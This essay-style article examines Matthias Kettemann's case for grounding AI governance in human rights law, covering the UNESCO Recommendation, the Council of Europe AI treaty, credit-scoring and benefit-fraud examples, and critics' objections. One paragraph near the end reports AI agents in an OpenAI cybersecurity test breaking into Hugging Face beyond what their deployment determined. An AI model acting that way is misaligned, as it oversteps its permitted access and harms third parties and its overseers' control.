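# Matthias C. Kettemann on human rights as the basis of international AI governance

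## Kettemann's argument and the human rights law it starts from

Matthias C. Kettemann is an international and internet lawyer who argues that states should build their rules for artificial intelligence (AI) on the human rights they have already accepted. Most people who have written rules for AI did not start from human rights. By mid-2020, one public inventory held 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines, as Kettemann noted in *UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik Künstlicher Intelligenz*, his German-language study of a UNESCO text on AI ethics. Chatham House, the London policy institute, found that many such documents never mention human rights and that, among those that do, only about 15 per cent use human rights as a framework.

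Kettemann heads research on new technologies and the future of law at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. He also holds a chair in legal theory at the University of Innsbruck and directs a research programme on online rules at the Hans Bredow Institute in Hamburg. According to his HIIG profile page, *Matthias C. Kettemann*, he has advised the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the security organisation OSCE and ministries in several countries, and has appeared as an expert in the German parliament. He studied law in Graz, in Geneva and at Harvard, and wrote his doctorate on the legal status of the individual in international law. His best-known book, *The Normative Order of the Internet* (2020), is named after his term for all the laws, private rules and technical standards that govern the internet, together with the principles that justify them.

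### Whom human rights law binds

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that bind states to respect, protect and fulfil the rights of individuals. A customary rule grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The founding text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, is not a treaty, but in 1966 states turned most of its content into two treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as life, privacy and free expression, and a second covenant covers economic, social and cultural rights such as health and education. There are also regional treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court in Strasbourg. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but Chatham House points out that every state has joined some of them.

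A state respects the right to privacy, for example, by keeping its own police from watching people without a legal basis. It protects the right by stopping others, such as a company that harvests photographs of faces, from violating it. To fulfil the right, the state has to make it real in practice, for instance by funding a data protection authority that answers complaints. Kettemann and Böck (2024) use the same scheme in *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, but call the third duty "implement" rather than "fulfil".

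Most rights have limits, and much of the law concerns how far a state may restrict them. When someone complains that a state has restricted a right such as peaceful assembly, the UN Human Rights Committee first asks whether the state interfered with the right. If it did, the Committee asks whether the interference was lawful, and whether it was necessary for and proportionate to an aim that the treaty allows. A few prohibitions, such as those on torture and slavery, leave governments no discretion.

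Human rights law applies to companies mainly through the state's duty to protect, which requires governments to take reasonable steps to prevent companies from harming human rights. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 also give companies their own responsibility to avoid causing or contributing to such harm, check for it regularly, and address it when it occurs. The Guiding Principles are not legally enforceable, as the Toronto law professor Anna Su (2022) stresses in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*.

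### From human choices to rules for AI

Kettemann's argument starts from the claim that AI is a "kontingente Technologie", a contingent technology. He makes this claim in the first of eight action points for German politicians and officials that open his UNESCO study, and adds that every decision about AI must follow ethical values, human rights and international law. He does not define the term there. In German social theory, "contingent" usually describes something that is neither necessary nor impossible, so that it could have turned out differently. His second action point fits that reading. There he writes that AI is no deus ex machina and that its life cycle begins when people write down what a system must do and pick the team that will decide on the training data. The argument depends on this premise because rules make sense only for someone who could act otherwise.

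Those choices already affect rights, as Kettemann and his Innsbruck colleague Caroline Böck argue in their 2024 paper, which the Austrian foreign ministry funded. Their clearest example is the Dutch benefits scandal, in which tax authorities for years used nationality data in an AI system to reclaim child benefits, especially from migrant families. They also cite COMPAS, a program that US courts consult in sentencing and parole hearings and that, by their account, rates black offenders as riskier than others accused of worse crimes. They are more cautious about advertising, saying only that algorithms that profile users "might" steer offers of credit or housing towards particular ethnic groups. The paper is a legal study and relies on other people's research for its facts. It also covers ways AI has benefited rights, such as by helping in the search for Covid-19 vaccines.

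Kettemann and Böck next turn to consent, counting more than seventy human rights treaties that followed the Universal Declaration and recalling that in Vienna in 1993 more than 170 states declared the universal nature of these rights to be "beyond question". A right belongs to a person regardless of the medium or machine in use, so Kettemann and Böck hold that the rights people have offline also apply online.

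They therefore conclude that lawmakers should work out what existing rights demand of AI rather than write an "International Bill of Rights 2.0". New rights, they warn, could complicate the law and dilute the protection people have now. They ask whether it makes more sense to call for a right to "digital dignity" or to get digital companies to bring their terms of service into line with existing rights. Their model is the European Union's recent digital legislation, including the AI Act. On their reading, it adds few substantive duties and instead makes companies assess, disclose and reduce risks.

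It is hard to dispute that existing rights cover AI, but the consent of states in 1948 or 1993 does not establish that those rights are enough. In an Oxford white paper, the legal scholar Yuval Shany asks whether human rights norms need revision to capture the new needs and interests that arise from opaque AI systems. Chatham House, which otherwise shares Kettemann's position, calls human rights "necessary but not sufficient" for governing AI.

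Kettemann and Böck themselves come close to making an exception for internet access. No UN covenant mentions a right to it, but they hold that one exists, "a fairly new right" that grew out of older ones such as free expression. If courts can derive that right, they can perhaps also derive a right to an explanation of an automated decision, or to a human who reviews it. Much of the disagreement over "new" rights is then about who adds them. Judges can add them slowly, case by case, through interpretation, while states can negotiate them but may bargain away parts of the existing text once they reopen it. The warning about dilution therefore applies far more to negotiation than to interpretation.

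### A worked example: credit scoring

Suppose a bank trains a model on several hundred thousand of its past lending decisions, in which staff turned down migrants more often than the migrants' finances warranted. The model never receives an applicant's nationality, but it reproduces the old pattern through postcode and employment history. The main right at stake is equality and non-discrimination. Privacy matters too, since the bank processes a lot of personal data.

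The duty to respect applies to the state's own actions. A public bank may not lend on such a basis, and the Dutch tax authorities breached this duty when they used nationality against families. Under the duty to protect, parliament has to forbid discriminatory lending by the private bank, and an authority needs the power to examine the bank's model and compare how different groups fare. To fulfil the right, the state must ensure that a rejected applicant can learn the reason, complain and get a wrong decision corrected. It also needs figures that would reveal a pattern of discrimination, and Kettemann and Böck want governments to collect more data on people who experience it.

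Under the Guiding Principles, the bank should test the model before and during use, fix it, and remedy the harm. This becomes a legal duty through national or European law. Human rights normally apply between a person and the state, but Kettemann and Böck also speak of their "horizontal application" to dealings between private parties. A court might then apply the ban on discrimination to the relationship between the bank and its customer.

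Under the usual legal test, a difference in treatment must serve a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Predicting repayment is a legitimate aim, and income is clearly relevant to it. Using nationality would be very unlikely to pass the test. Lawyers would argue over postcode, and the bank's data scientists could not work out from the test alone which statistic they should equalise between groups.

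### The "killing machine" essay

Kettemann has used credit scoring as an example himself, for a different purpose. In late February 2026 the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story that presented AI as a potential "killing machine", as dangerous as the invention of the atomic bomb. Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn, HIIG's head of science communication, responded on the institute's blog in March with *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026). Their essay does not mention human rights law, but it shares with Kettemann's larger argument the premise that people make AI and could make it differently.

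They first complain that *Der Spiegel* lumped together language models that hackers exploit, AI-guided drones over Ukraine, autonomous combat jets and Chinese robots, which have little in common. In their view, the article linked these by invoking an artificial general intelligence, able to match or surpass humans at any intellectual task. They write that no such system exists and that researchers dispute whether one ever will. They describe the automated systems that already make decisions about people as "often narrow and domain-specific". That fairly describes a credit model, but it fits the language models on the magazine's list much less well, since the same model can write a letter or help to break into a computer network.

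Kettemann and Efferenn's central claim, taken from science and technology studies, is that machines act only because people deploy them. AI systems have no intentions or interests, and a killer drone is the product of human decisions. They argue that people who see machines as autonomous decision-makers will fear them, while people who see them as tools used inside institutions will try to design those institutions well. In the bank example, a model estimates whether an applicant will repay, and a credit officer then asks what it may have missed, such as a sound business whose young owner has no long credit history. Kettemann and Efferenn worry about slower, less dramatic dangers than a robot uprising, such as shift rosters based on criteria the workers never see, biased training data, and systems that their own developers cannot fully explain.

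On this view, responsibility cannot be automated. A predictive policing program does not decide whom officers stop, but its output determines who comes under scrutiny, so responsibility "shifts, but does not disappear". Drawing on HIIG's research project *Human in the Loop?*, the authors ask for the right people in the right positions, with clear lines of responsibility and a real chance to exercise judgement. Merely adding more people to the process does not help. They also say the best systems are humble, pausing when the data are thin or a case is too complex.

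The essay deals with extinction in a few lines. *Der Spiegel* had quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 25 per cent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as putting it at 10 to 20 per cent. Kettemann and Efferenn reply that there is "no scientific way to assess the validity" of such figures. This is a reasonable complaint about false precision, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the number. But it applies equally to a confident estimate near zero. If we don't know the probability, we don't know whether the risk deserves less attention than biased lending, and Kettemann and Efferenn offer no argument on that point beyond remarking that the apocalyptic story distracts.

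Autonomous weapons are their strongest example of such distraction. They note that *Der Spiegel* described the weapons vividly but never used the term diplomats use in negotiations, lethal autonomous weapons systems. States have discussed binding rules since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the essay, 156 states voted in December 2025 for a UN General Assembly resolution that called for the responsible use of such systems. The essay adds that armies in current wars use AI mainly to speed up decisions, analyse intelligence and plan operations, and that what matters is the conditions under which humans stay in control. Governments therefore have a forum and a vocabulary for the issue, but there is less evidence of results, since the talks were still going on after twelve years when the essay appeared and the resolution does not bind states.

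In 2024 Kettemann had gone further, arguing with Böck that a machine's "decision" to kill is always arbitrary because machines lack the reason and conscience that the Universal Declaration ascribes to human beings. They concluded that using such weapons violates the right to life. If that is right, a resolution on their responsible use is too weak. The 2026 essay cites the vote but does not address this point.

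### Objections

Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build most AI. Kettemann and Böck are inconsistent about whether human rights law also binds companies. Early in their paper they write that digital platforms "have human rights obligations", but in the recommendations they say only that some horizontal effect "seems plausible". The more cautious claim is closer to current law. Su writes that international enforcement does not exist beyond the power to stigmatise, although regional systems such as the European one may do better.

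The best reply is that the treaties reach companies through governments. Lottie Lane (2022) reports in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that in 2020 the UN committee overseeing economic and social rights told states to legally require private actors to check their effects on human rights. Su describes how Canadian privacy authorities ruled against Clearview AI, a US facial recognition firm, for mass surveillance of Canadians, and rejected its argument that Canadian law did not apply to it. This reply holds wherever a capable state wants to act, but fails where the state is the company's customer. Su's example is SenseNets, a Chinese firm whose facial recognition is used to surveil Uyghurs in Xinjiang. She sees no clear legal remedy against the firm.

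Other critics find human rights too general to guide an engineer. In 2022 Lane found no express mention of AI in any human rights treaty or other primary source of international law, a gap that the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 has begun to close. She examined 99 laws, guidelines and strategies and concluded that they make the law clearer, but that companies' responsibilities, and rights other than privacy, still badly need clarification. For instance, it is unclear where the state's obligations end when a public authority uses a system that a private firm developed.

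Chatham House answers that human rights law, unlike most ethics codes, has a tested method for weighing one interest against another, backed by decades of court rulings. Su similarly argues that human rights law at least narrows the range of definitions of fairness, of which computer scientists have at least 21. Both are right, but the method is more useful to a judge reviewing a past decision than to a programmer who has to choose a threshold. Somebody must translate the right into a technical requirement. Kettemann asks for that translation, so the objection weakens his argument less than it would weaken a claim that rights alone suffice, though it makes the choice of who does the translating very important.

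The translator may also have an interest in the result. Su worries that companies turn human rights into an audit they can pass. After UN investigators concluded that Facebook had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against Myanmar's Rohingya minority, the company commissioned a human rights impact assessment. According to Su, the assessors found that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to harm, but two researchers later judged that the assessors had not adequately examined the most serious effects. At the Bisha mine in Eritrea, an outside auditor called the risk of child labour "remote", and in 2020 the Canadian Supreme Court allowed workers who alleged torture there to sue the mine's Canadian parent company. States borrow the language too. China's first national statement on AI ethics, for example, refers to respect for human rights. Su adds that assessments also tend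 to leave out the question of whether anyone should build the system at all.

Ethics codes are at least as easy to abuse, and no court enforces them, which is the core of Chatham House's defence. The Bisha case partly supports this, since a court gave the workers a hearing after the audit had been reassuring. In the UNESCO study, Kettemann writes that internal reviews are not enough, and asks German lawmakers to set clearer rules for monitoring AI and to give users a legal right to see transparency records. Such a law would make empty assessments easier to expose, but only in countries that pass one.

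The framework may still not reach the largest dangers. Sue Anne Teo (2024) argues in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights* that AI may unsettle the assumptions on which human rights rest, as well as interfere with particular rights. In Teo's view, even broad readings of human dignity cannot answer some of the new challenges. Kettemann and Böck, by contrast, argue that because the meaning of dignity is not fixed, lawyers can develop one that suits the digital age.

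On catastrophic risk, their strongest basis is the right to life, which obliges states to protect life by law. Nothing in that right excludes dangers that are unprecedented or that threaten everyone at once. Kettemann and Böck also say that people today have a duty to preserve the next generations' freedom, though their examples are environmental damage and digital waste. The practical difficulty is that human rights law has developed mostly through cases that identifiable victims brought after the harm, and a catastrophe may leave no opportunity for such cases. A state that took its duty to protect life seriously would have to act before the harm, on evidence that Kettemann and Efferenn consider unscientific.

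AI agents that do things nobody asked of them also challenge the essay. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The claim that responsibility stays with humans survives, because OpenAI built the agents and ran the test. The break-in is not evidence about the odds of extinction, and it does not show that machines have interests of their own in any sense that would relieve people of blame. But the contrast between machines that act and machines that people merely deploy is harder to maintain, because people deployed these agents and the agents then took a course that their deployment had not determined. For a human rights lawyer, this shifts the emphasis of the duty to protect towards what a state demands before a company switches such a system on.

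## The UNESCO Recommendation: how non-binding rules are meant to work

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the most widely accepted international text on what states should demand of AI systems. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. It is not a treaty, and no court can enforce it. The German Commission for UNESCO immediately commissioned a study of what Germany would have to do in response. Kettemann wrote the study with six younger researchers, and in it he explains how non-binding rules are supposed to change what governments do. The Commission had an interest in his conclusions, since part of its job is to promote the Recommendation in Germany.

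### From values to an impact assessment

The Recommendation sets out values such as human dignity, then principles such as transparency and human oversight. It ends with tasks for governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and work, and health. Kettemann cares most about the tasks, because in his view most other AI ethics codes stop at general principles. He also credits the negotiators with covering subjects that earlier AI rules had neglected, including the environment, gender, education and the position of poorer countries. The scope is very wide, and the preamble even lists effects on "the human mind" (UNESCO, 2021).

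The ethical impact assessment comes closest to a legal procedure. Governments are supposed to create a framework in which developers and users of an AI system identify its benefits and risks and propose ways to prevent, reduce and monitor harm. If a system could endanger human rights, they should test it broadly before it reaches the market, under real conditions where necessary. Monitoring continues for as long as the system exists and covers the data and the people involved as well as the algorithm. Governments should put the procedure for public authorities into law, with outside reviewers, a role for citizens and, where appropriate, publication of the results. A network of independent AI ethics officers would check the assessments.

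In the Dutch benefits scandal, such a procedure would have required the tax authorities to examine the effects of using nationality data before they started, let outsiders look at the results, and keep checking while the system ran. They might well have found the problem years earlier. But the Recommendation gives nobody the power to forbid a system that does badly in its assessment. A state would have to create that power itself, and Kettemann notes that states remain free to choose their means. That freedom made it easier for 193 governments to agree, but it also makes it harder to show that any one of them has failed to comply.

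### Soft law, and ethics as an "alternative"

Soft law is text that states have agreed internationally but that does not formally bind them. No court can enforce it, but it creates expectations about how states will behave. Kettemann classes the whole Recommendation as soft law, though he finds some of its commitments stronger than others. He argues that it differs from an ordinary resolution or declaration because states negotiated it in as much detail as a treaty. A committee of 24 experts wrote the first draft. Government experts then met online in April and June 2021 and needed more than a hundred hours to settle the wording. Around three hundred people took part, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021).

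Governments rarely spend that long negotiating a text they expect to have no effect. Still, some of them may have accepted strong wording because it did not bind them. Kettemann makes a similar point but sees it as an advantage. Because the negotiators were writing an ethical recommendation, they could include both strong human rights language and practical tasks. He thinks a binding global AI law would not have got that far, since states did not yet agree on legal rules for such a new technology.

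Kettemann describes ethics as an alternative to human rights, not as "less" than them, and says that in many areas it protects the same things. If a state breaks an ethical commitment rather than a treaty, other governments can only put pressure on it, though he adds that this is at least something. He also sees an advantage in ethical commitments, because they plainly require continuing effort, whereas some states treat their duties under a human rights treaty as finished once they have signed.

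That last argument is hard to accept. A government cynical enough to sign a treaty and ignore it can easily do the same with a recommendation, and its critics will have no court to turn to. Kettemann partly concedes this in a footnote, where he mentions the undeniable advantages of legal systems that can resort to coercion.

The word "alternative" also fits badly with his claim that human rights law is the basis for governing AI. If existing rights cover AI, as he and Böck argued in 2024, states did not need a new consensus in 2021 for the law to apply. And Chatham House preferred human rights to ethics codes mainly because human rights have the backing of courts, which the Recommendation lacks.

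Elsewhere in the study, Kettemann describes a more modest role for ethics that does fit. He writes that ethical rules always rest on human rights obligations, and that they help lawyers interpret legal norms and officials design policy. On this reading, the treaties establish what a state owes people, and the Recommendation is a first attempt, agreed worldwide, to work out what that means for AI. This would answer part of the complaint that human rights are too general to guide an engineer. It would not make the Recommendation binding, a point Kettemann blurs in his conclusion by calling on member states to meet their obligation under international law ("völkerrechtlichen Verpflichtung"). Their clear obligation to UNESCO is to submit a progress report every four years.

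### The OECD, the EU and the two AI powers

In May 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had adopted its own AI recommendation, with five principles: inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness, and accountability. Kettemann finds these so universal that hardly anyone could object to them, and too abstract to guide governments. He sees a commercial slant, since the OECD asks states to create a policy environment that favours AI and to move it quickly from research to use. He also criticises the OECD's definition of an AI system as so broad that it is unclear how AI differs from other software.

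Unlike the UNESCO Recommendation, the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 was meant to be directly binding. It borrowed its method from product safety law, sorting AI uses into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Kettemann calls it ambitious but repeats the criticism that it gave people affected by AI too few ways to complain or go to court. He also lists measures that UNESCO's members had agreed on but the Commission had left out. For example, the draft let only authorities demand a high-risk system's operating logs, and it didn't require anyone to publish an impact assessment or study how AI affects poverty.

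Much of Kettemann's case for UNESCO is that its Recommendation has the support of more states. By his count, 193 states committed themselves to it, while 46 took part in the OECD's rules and any rules from the Council of Europe would have covered 47. However, Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the Recommendation opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, yet some of the states that adopted it are known to use AI for surveillance, often of minorities and dissidents.

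Kettemann writes that China accounts for the largest share of AI production and already uses the technology in ways that raise human rights problems. China repeatedly criticised human rights provisions during the negotiations, and he reports that observers found its eventual agreement especially remarkable. Lutz Möller, deputy secretary-general of the German Commission, later told the Bundestag that China had tried by every means to stop the text at the last minute. Both accounts can be true, but Möller's makes China's agreement look less like a change of mind.

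The United States, which Kettemann calls the largest user of AI, was not a UNESCO member in 2021. The count of 193 governments is therefore a little misleading, because it leaves out the country where many of the leading AI companies are based. The United States followed the talks closely as an observer, and the German Commission's Jeannine Hausmann said it was not unhappy with the outcome. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

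### What Kettemann asks of Germany

Kettemann turns the Recommendation into eight action points for German politicians and officials. The first two are general demands that AI respect human rights and that the rules apply throughout a system's life. Under the other six, data should be as open as possible, AI should contribute to social diversity, the public should oversee it, people in poorer countries should have access to it, it should serve the UN's sustainable development goals, and standards should result from inclusive negotiations.

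Public oversight is the most concrete of these. Besides the legal right to see a system's transparency records, he wants public authorities to monitor the AI they themselves use. He suggests that the Bundestag's office of technology assessment could host ethical impact assessments. He also asks the government to ensure that researchers can access data without breaching privacy, so that large companies do not monopolise it. He wants selected civil society groups to have access too, because they can act as watchdogs and pursue different interests from academics. He says less about how to get companies to share their data. In the chapter on data policy, he admits that some companies' business models give them reason to refuse, but says the state could encourage them to share more.

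His eighth point, about standards, may matter most in practice, because standards bodies will do much of the work of translating rights into technical requirements. The EU draft left much of the technical detail to these bodies, where Kettemann sees industry strongly represented while outside groups struggle to get in. He therefore wants civil society, data protection authorities, consumer organisations and vulnerable groups to take part. In a later chapter he proposes experiments that would give people affected by AI a formal say, as German employees have through their works councils. In September 2024 the German labour ministry was still co-financing an event on how to get civil society into standard-setting.

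The detailed chapters compare German law and policy with the Recommendation in five of its eleven areas. Germany lacked a clear legal framework for ethical impact assessments, partly because it was waiting for the EU. Self-assessment by public authorities was only planned. Some narrower rules existed, such as a duty to label social bots (automated social media accounts). In development policy, Kettemann found that the government hardly mentioned private companies, and he said it should involve more researchers from poorer countries.

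The gender chapter contains the strongest criticism. The word "gender" appeared only once in the government's 2018 AI strategy, and neither the family ministry nor the federal anti-discrimination agency was actively involved from the start. Only 16 per cent of AI specialists in Germany were women, compared with 22 per cent worldwide, and women in the sector earned on average 25 per cent less than men. Kettemann also criticises UNESCO here, saying the Recommendation is superficial despite its emphasis on representation.

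Kettemann is sometimes generous about what counts as progress. He concludes, for instance, that Germany and the EU had largely taken up UNESCO's call for impact assessments and only had to implement it everywhere. His evidence is an EU draft and proposals from two German advisory bodies, none of which was law. A few pages later he writes, more accurately, that Germany still had a lot of catching up to do.

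### Persuading the Bundestag

On 28 September 2022 Kettemann presented his findings to the Bundestag's digital committee, together with three members of the German Commission's staff. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 18. Sitzung* (2022), which paraphrases the speakers, he proposed a public register of AI systems, written so that ordinary citizens could use it. It would cover the administration's present and future systems. He later extended the proposal to every socially relevant use of AI that interferes with civil rights beyond a certain intensity. He also said people should learn when AI plays a part in a decision about them, and get an explanation if the decision seriously affects their rights.

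Armand Zorn, a Social Democrat, asked how UNESCO had got states interested in turning a recommendation into law. Kettemann replied that it did not need to become hard law straight away, and that it was better to start by citing the text to persuade governments. Repeated references, he said, could gradually turn its duties into customary law. This is his most ambitious claim about how the Recommendation is meant to work, because those duties would then be legally binding.

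Some of his other answers were less convincing. Asked about the tension between innovation and strong protection, he said there was no substantial conflict and that only people acting in bad faith invented one. Yet in the same answer he complained that the draft AI Act defined AI too broadly and would burden medium-sized companies, which is the kind of conflict he had been asked about. He also ruled out major changes to the draft, but ChatGPT appeared two months later, and the final Act of 2024 added rules for general-purpose AI models.

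Joana Cotar of the far-right AfD asked whether telling companies to hire more diverse teams was overreach. Kettemann answered that companies needed freedom in hiring but also an occasional push. When Cotar asked why so few women worked in German AI despite all the programmes to attract them, Möller pointed out that the Recommendation addresses states, not companies. Human rights treaties have the same limit. At the end, the committee resolved to take note.

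The appeals continued in Austria, where a new advisory board on AI ethics at the Austrian Commission for UNESCO issued a statement on 5 July 2023, the Österreichische UNESCO-Kommission's *Zur Dringlichkeit der Umsetzung der UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023). The board warned that technology was moving much faster than regulation, said Austria also needed to act urgently, and recommended UNESCO's text as a guide. The statement proposed no specific law. It also didn't name the board's members, so it is not evidence of Kettemann's own views. He was due to speak two weeks earlier at an online event on applying the EU, Council of Europe and UNESCO rules together, but the invitation, the Österreichische UNESCO-Kommission's *UNESCO-Talk Ethische KI in Europa* (2023), doesn't include his position.

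Kettemann has since helped write UNESCO ethics texts. Leibniz-HBI's *Matthias C. Kettemann in World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* announced his four-year appointment as one of 18 experts on the commission that advises UNESCO on the ethics of science. In September 2025 the commission adopted a report on quantum computing, which his institute lists under his name as Kettemann (2025), in *Report of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge*. The report was a collective work, so its positions are not his alone. In what appears to be a comment on this report, the education writer Stephen Downes welcomed UNESCO's early interest but thought the report could, in broad strokes, have been about "the ethics of anything". Kettemann had made much the same criticism of the OECD's principles.

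### What states did with it

In his UNESCO study, Kettemann wrote that the Recommendation's success must be measured by the laws, programmes and funding that states adopt on the basis of it. UNESCO offers governments a readiness assessment, which surveys a country's laws, institutions and skills, and a tool for carrying out ethical impact assessments. When Germany first reported to UNESCO in February 2025, it had used neither and said it had no interest in doing so with UNESCO's secretariat. It explained that the German Commission had commissioned Kettemann's study instead of a readiness assessment.

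When UNESCO asked about binding duties, such as telling people that AI is involved in a decision about them, the government mostly cited the EU's AI Act. It had no national AI ethics commission and no single framework for closing the digital gender gap, though it listed many separate programmes. The clearest result of the Recommendation was in foreign aid. Under the German programme FAIR Forward, experts from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region helped turn UNESCO's principles into a procedure for finding and reducing the risks of AI projects, and tested it in six partner countries.

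By Kettemann's test, the Recommendation had therefore led to programmes in Germany but to no law that the government could name. Some of what he wanted became law through the EU. The final AI Act requires public bodies and some companies, including banks that use AI for credit scoring, to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. It also gives people a right to complain and, in some cases, to an explanation. UNESCO's text may have helped make such ideas respectable, but the Commission's draft of the Act came seven months before the Recommendation, and Germany did not connect the two in its answers.

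Germany is not an ideal test case, because binding EU law would have superseded a recommendation there anyway. The Recommendation should make more difference in countries without such law, and UNESCO has worked on readiness assessments with dozens of governments. These assessments show officials what is missing and give critics something to quote, but a government can complete one without changing anything.

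There is little sign so far that the Recommendation is becoming customary law, as Kettemann hoped it would. Five years is not necessarily too short, since the International Court of Justice accepted in 1969 that a customary rule can form quickly. But the court required extensive and virtually uniform practice, and states would also have to believe that the law obliges them. A government does not show such a belief by citing a text that everyone adopted as non-binding. On mass surveillance, where the Recommendation's wording is among its clearest, several member states act contrary to it.

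## The Council of Europe: from feasibility study to binding treaty

States can also bind themselves to rules for AI by treaty, and the Council of Europe was the first organisation to get them to agree on one. Based in Strasbourg, it has 46 member states and works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Every member has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so people who believe a member state has violated their rights can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights once they have exhausted their options in the national courts.

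Before the Council of Europe had an AI treaty, Kettemann worked for it on free speech. According to HIIG, the Council published *Freedom of Expression on the Internet* (2020), which he wrote with Wolfgang Benedek, an international lawyer from Graz. In 2022 and 2023 he gave talks on the Council's 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries, companies such as search engines and social networks that carry or rank what other people publish. Under the recommendation, which is not legally binding, governments should order companies to remove content only on a clear legal basis, and companies should explain their rules and let users complain.

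### The feasibility study

In September 2019 the Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether a legal instrument on AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI published its study in December 2020, and Kettemann assessed it a year later in his work for the German Commission for UNESCO.

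According to Kettemann, CAHAI reviewed human rights treaties, ethics guidelines and national AI strategies and found no binding international instrument designed for AI. It found many overlapping texts, which made consistent interpretation harder and did not guarantee a common level of protection. CAHAI concluded that human rights protection had gaps and recommended a binding instrument with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, plus more detailed binding and non-binding rules for particular sectors.

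This may seem to contradict Kettemann's view that existing rights already cover AI, but the two are compatible. CAHAI wanted to specify what each existing right covers when AI is involved, how people can invoke it, and what developers and users of AI must do, rather than look for missing rights. No provision of the final treaty is intended to create new human rights either, according to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report. Kettemann and Böck took that position in the same year.

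Kettemann calls the CAHAI study very valuable but distinguishes it from the UNESCO Recommendation. CAHAI's experts, he writes, did not have to seek consensus, whereas diplomats negotiated UNESCO's text. He slightly overstates the difference, since member governments appointed CAHAI's members, but a study can recommend binding law without settling what every government will accept. In 2021 he thought consensus on legal rules was out of reach. Governments reached it two and a half years later, though they needed very flexible wording to do so.

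A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over from CAHAI and ran the negotiations. The member states, the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, took part, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. Jasper Finke, who presented the treaty at a session that Digital Watch summarised, said the negotiators had only a year and a half. The member states' foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 (Agence Europe, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*). The treaty, the Framework Convention, opened for signature in Vilnius in September (Council of Europe, 2024).

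### A benefits system under the treaty

In a hypothetical case, a city pays a software company to run a system for detecting benefit fraud. The city's country has ratified the treaty, and the treaty is in force. The system gives each housing benefit claim a risk score, and caseworkers suspend payment when the score is high. The drafters had such cases in mind, since the explanatory report lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that states should consider.

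A system must first count as AI, which under the treaty means that it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The drafters took this definition from the OECD, which had revised it in 2023, two years after Kettemann complained that the old one hardly distinguished AI from other software. The drafters wanted to exclude simpler programs that only carry out rules written by people. A model trained on past fraud cases is therefore covered, but a program that only rejects applicants above the legal income limit is probably not.

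The treaty binds states and the EU, not the software company. But a state must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The explanatory report expressly includes companies under contract to a public authority, so the city can't avoid these rules by outsourcing. For countries that join, this settles part of what Lane found unclear in 2022.

Seven principles then apply: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Equality is likely to cause the most trouble here because the system, like the bank's credit model, may reproduce an old bias, for instance if inspectors used to investigate migrants more often than other people. The state must have measures to ensure that the system respects the ban on discrimination. It must also try to overcome existing inequalities, as far as its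 other human rights obligations call for this. It does not have to pass a new law, because the treaty lets states "adopt or maintain" measures, so an old anti-discrimination act may be enough.

The most practical obligations concern risk. The state must have rules for identifying, preventing and reducing risks to human rights throughout the system's life, taking into account how severe and probable the harm is. The rules must require monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and after major changes, and consideration of the views of those affected. In this case, someone should compare the scores of different groups of claimants before any payment stops, and again when the company retrains the model. The state can classify risks itself or leave the assessment to the city and the company. It must also consider whether to ban or suspend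 uses it finds incompatible with human rights, but it makes that judgement alone.

The Council has developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for such assessments. EuroDIG's *Pre 02 2025* (2025) records that Mario Hernández Ramos, chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, presented it alongside the treaty. According to Digital Watch, the aim is to make it usable by small companies and municipalities, with training tools and shared knowledge libraries.

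If a claimant loses her housing benefit, she must be able to complain to a competent authority and must have enough information to contest the decision and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. The explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of a safeguard. It adds that the reviewers should, where appropriate, have the necessary competence, training and authority. Kettemann and Efferenn asked for much the same in their essay on the "killing machine".

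However, she has a right to information only if the system can significantly affect human rights, and the information has to be enough for her to contest a decision only if the system made or "substantially informed" that decision. Losing the rent money should meet the first condition. On the second, the city could argue that the caseworker decided and that the score was just one item in the file. Each state defines "substantially informed" within the limits of human rights law. A state that accepted the city's argument too easily would remove most of the protection, since many such systems have a human who formally signs off.

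Finally, the state must name at least one independent body to oversee compliance and give it sufficient powers, expertise and resources. Under the explanatory report, this body may sit inside a government department if it keeps enough distance from the officials it supervises. Within two years of joining, the state must also report to the Conference of the Parties, where representatives of all participating states meet.

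### What governments may leave out

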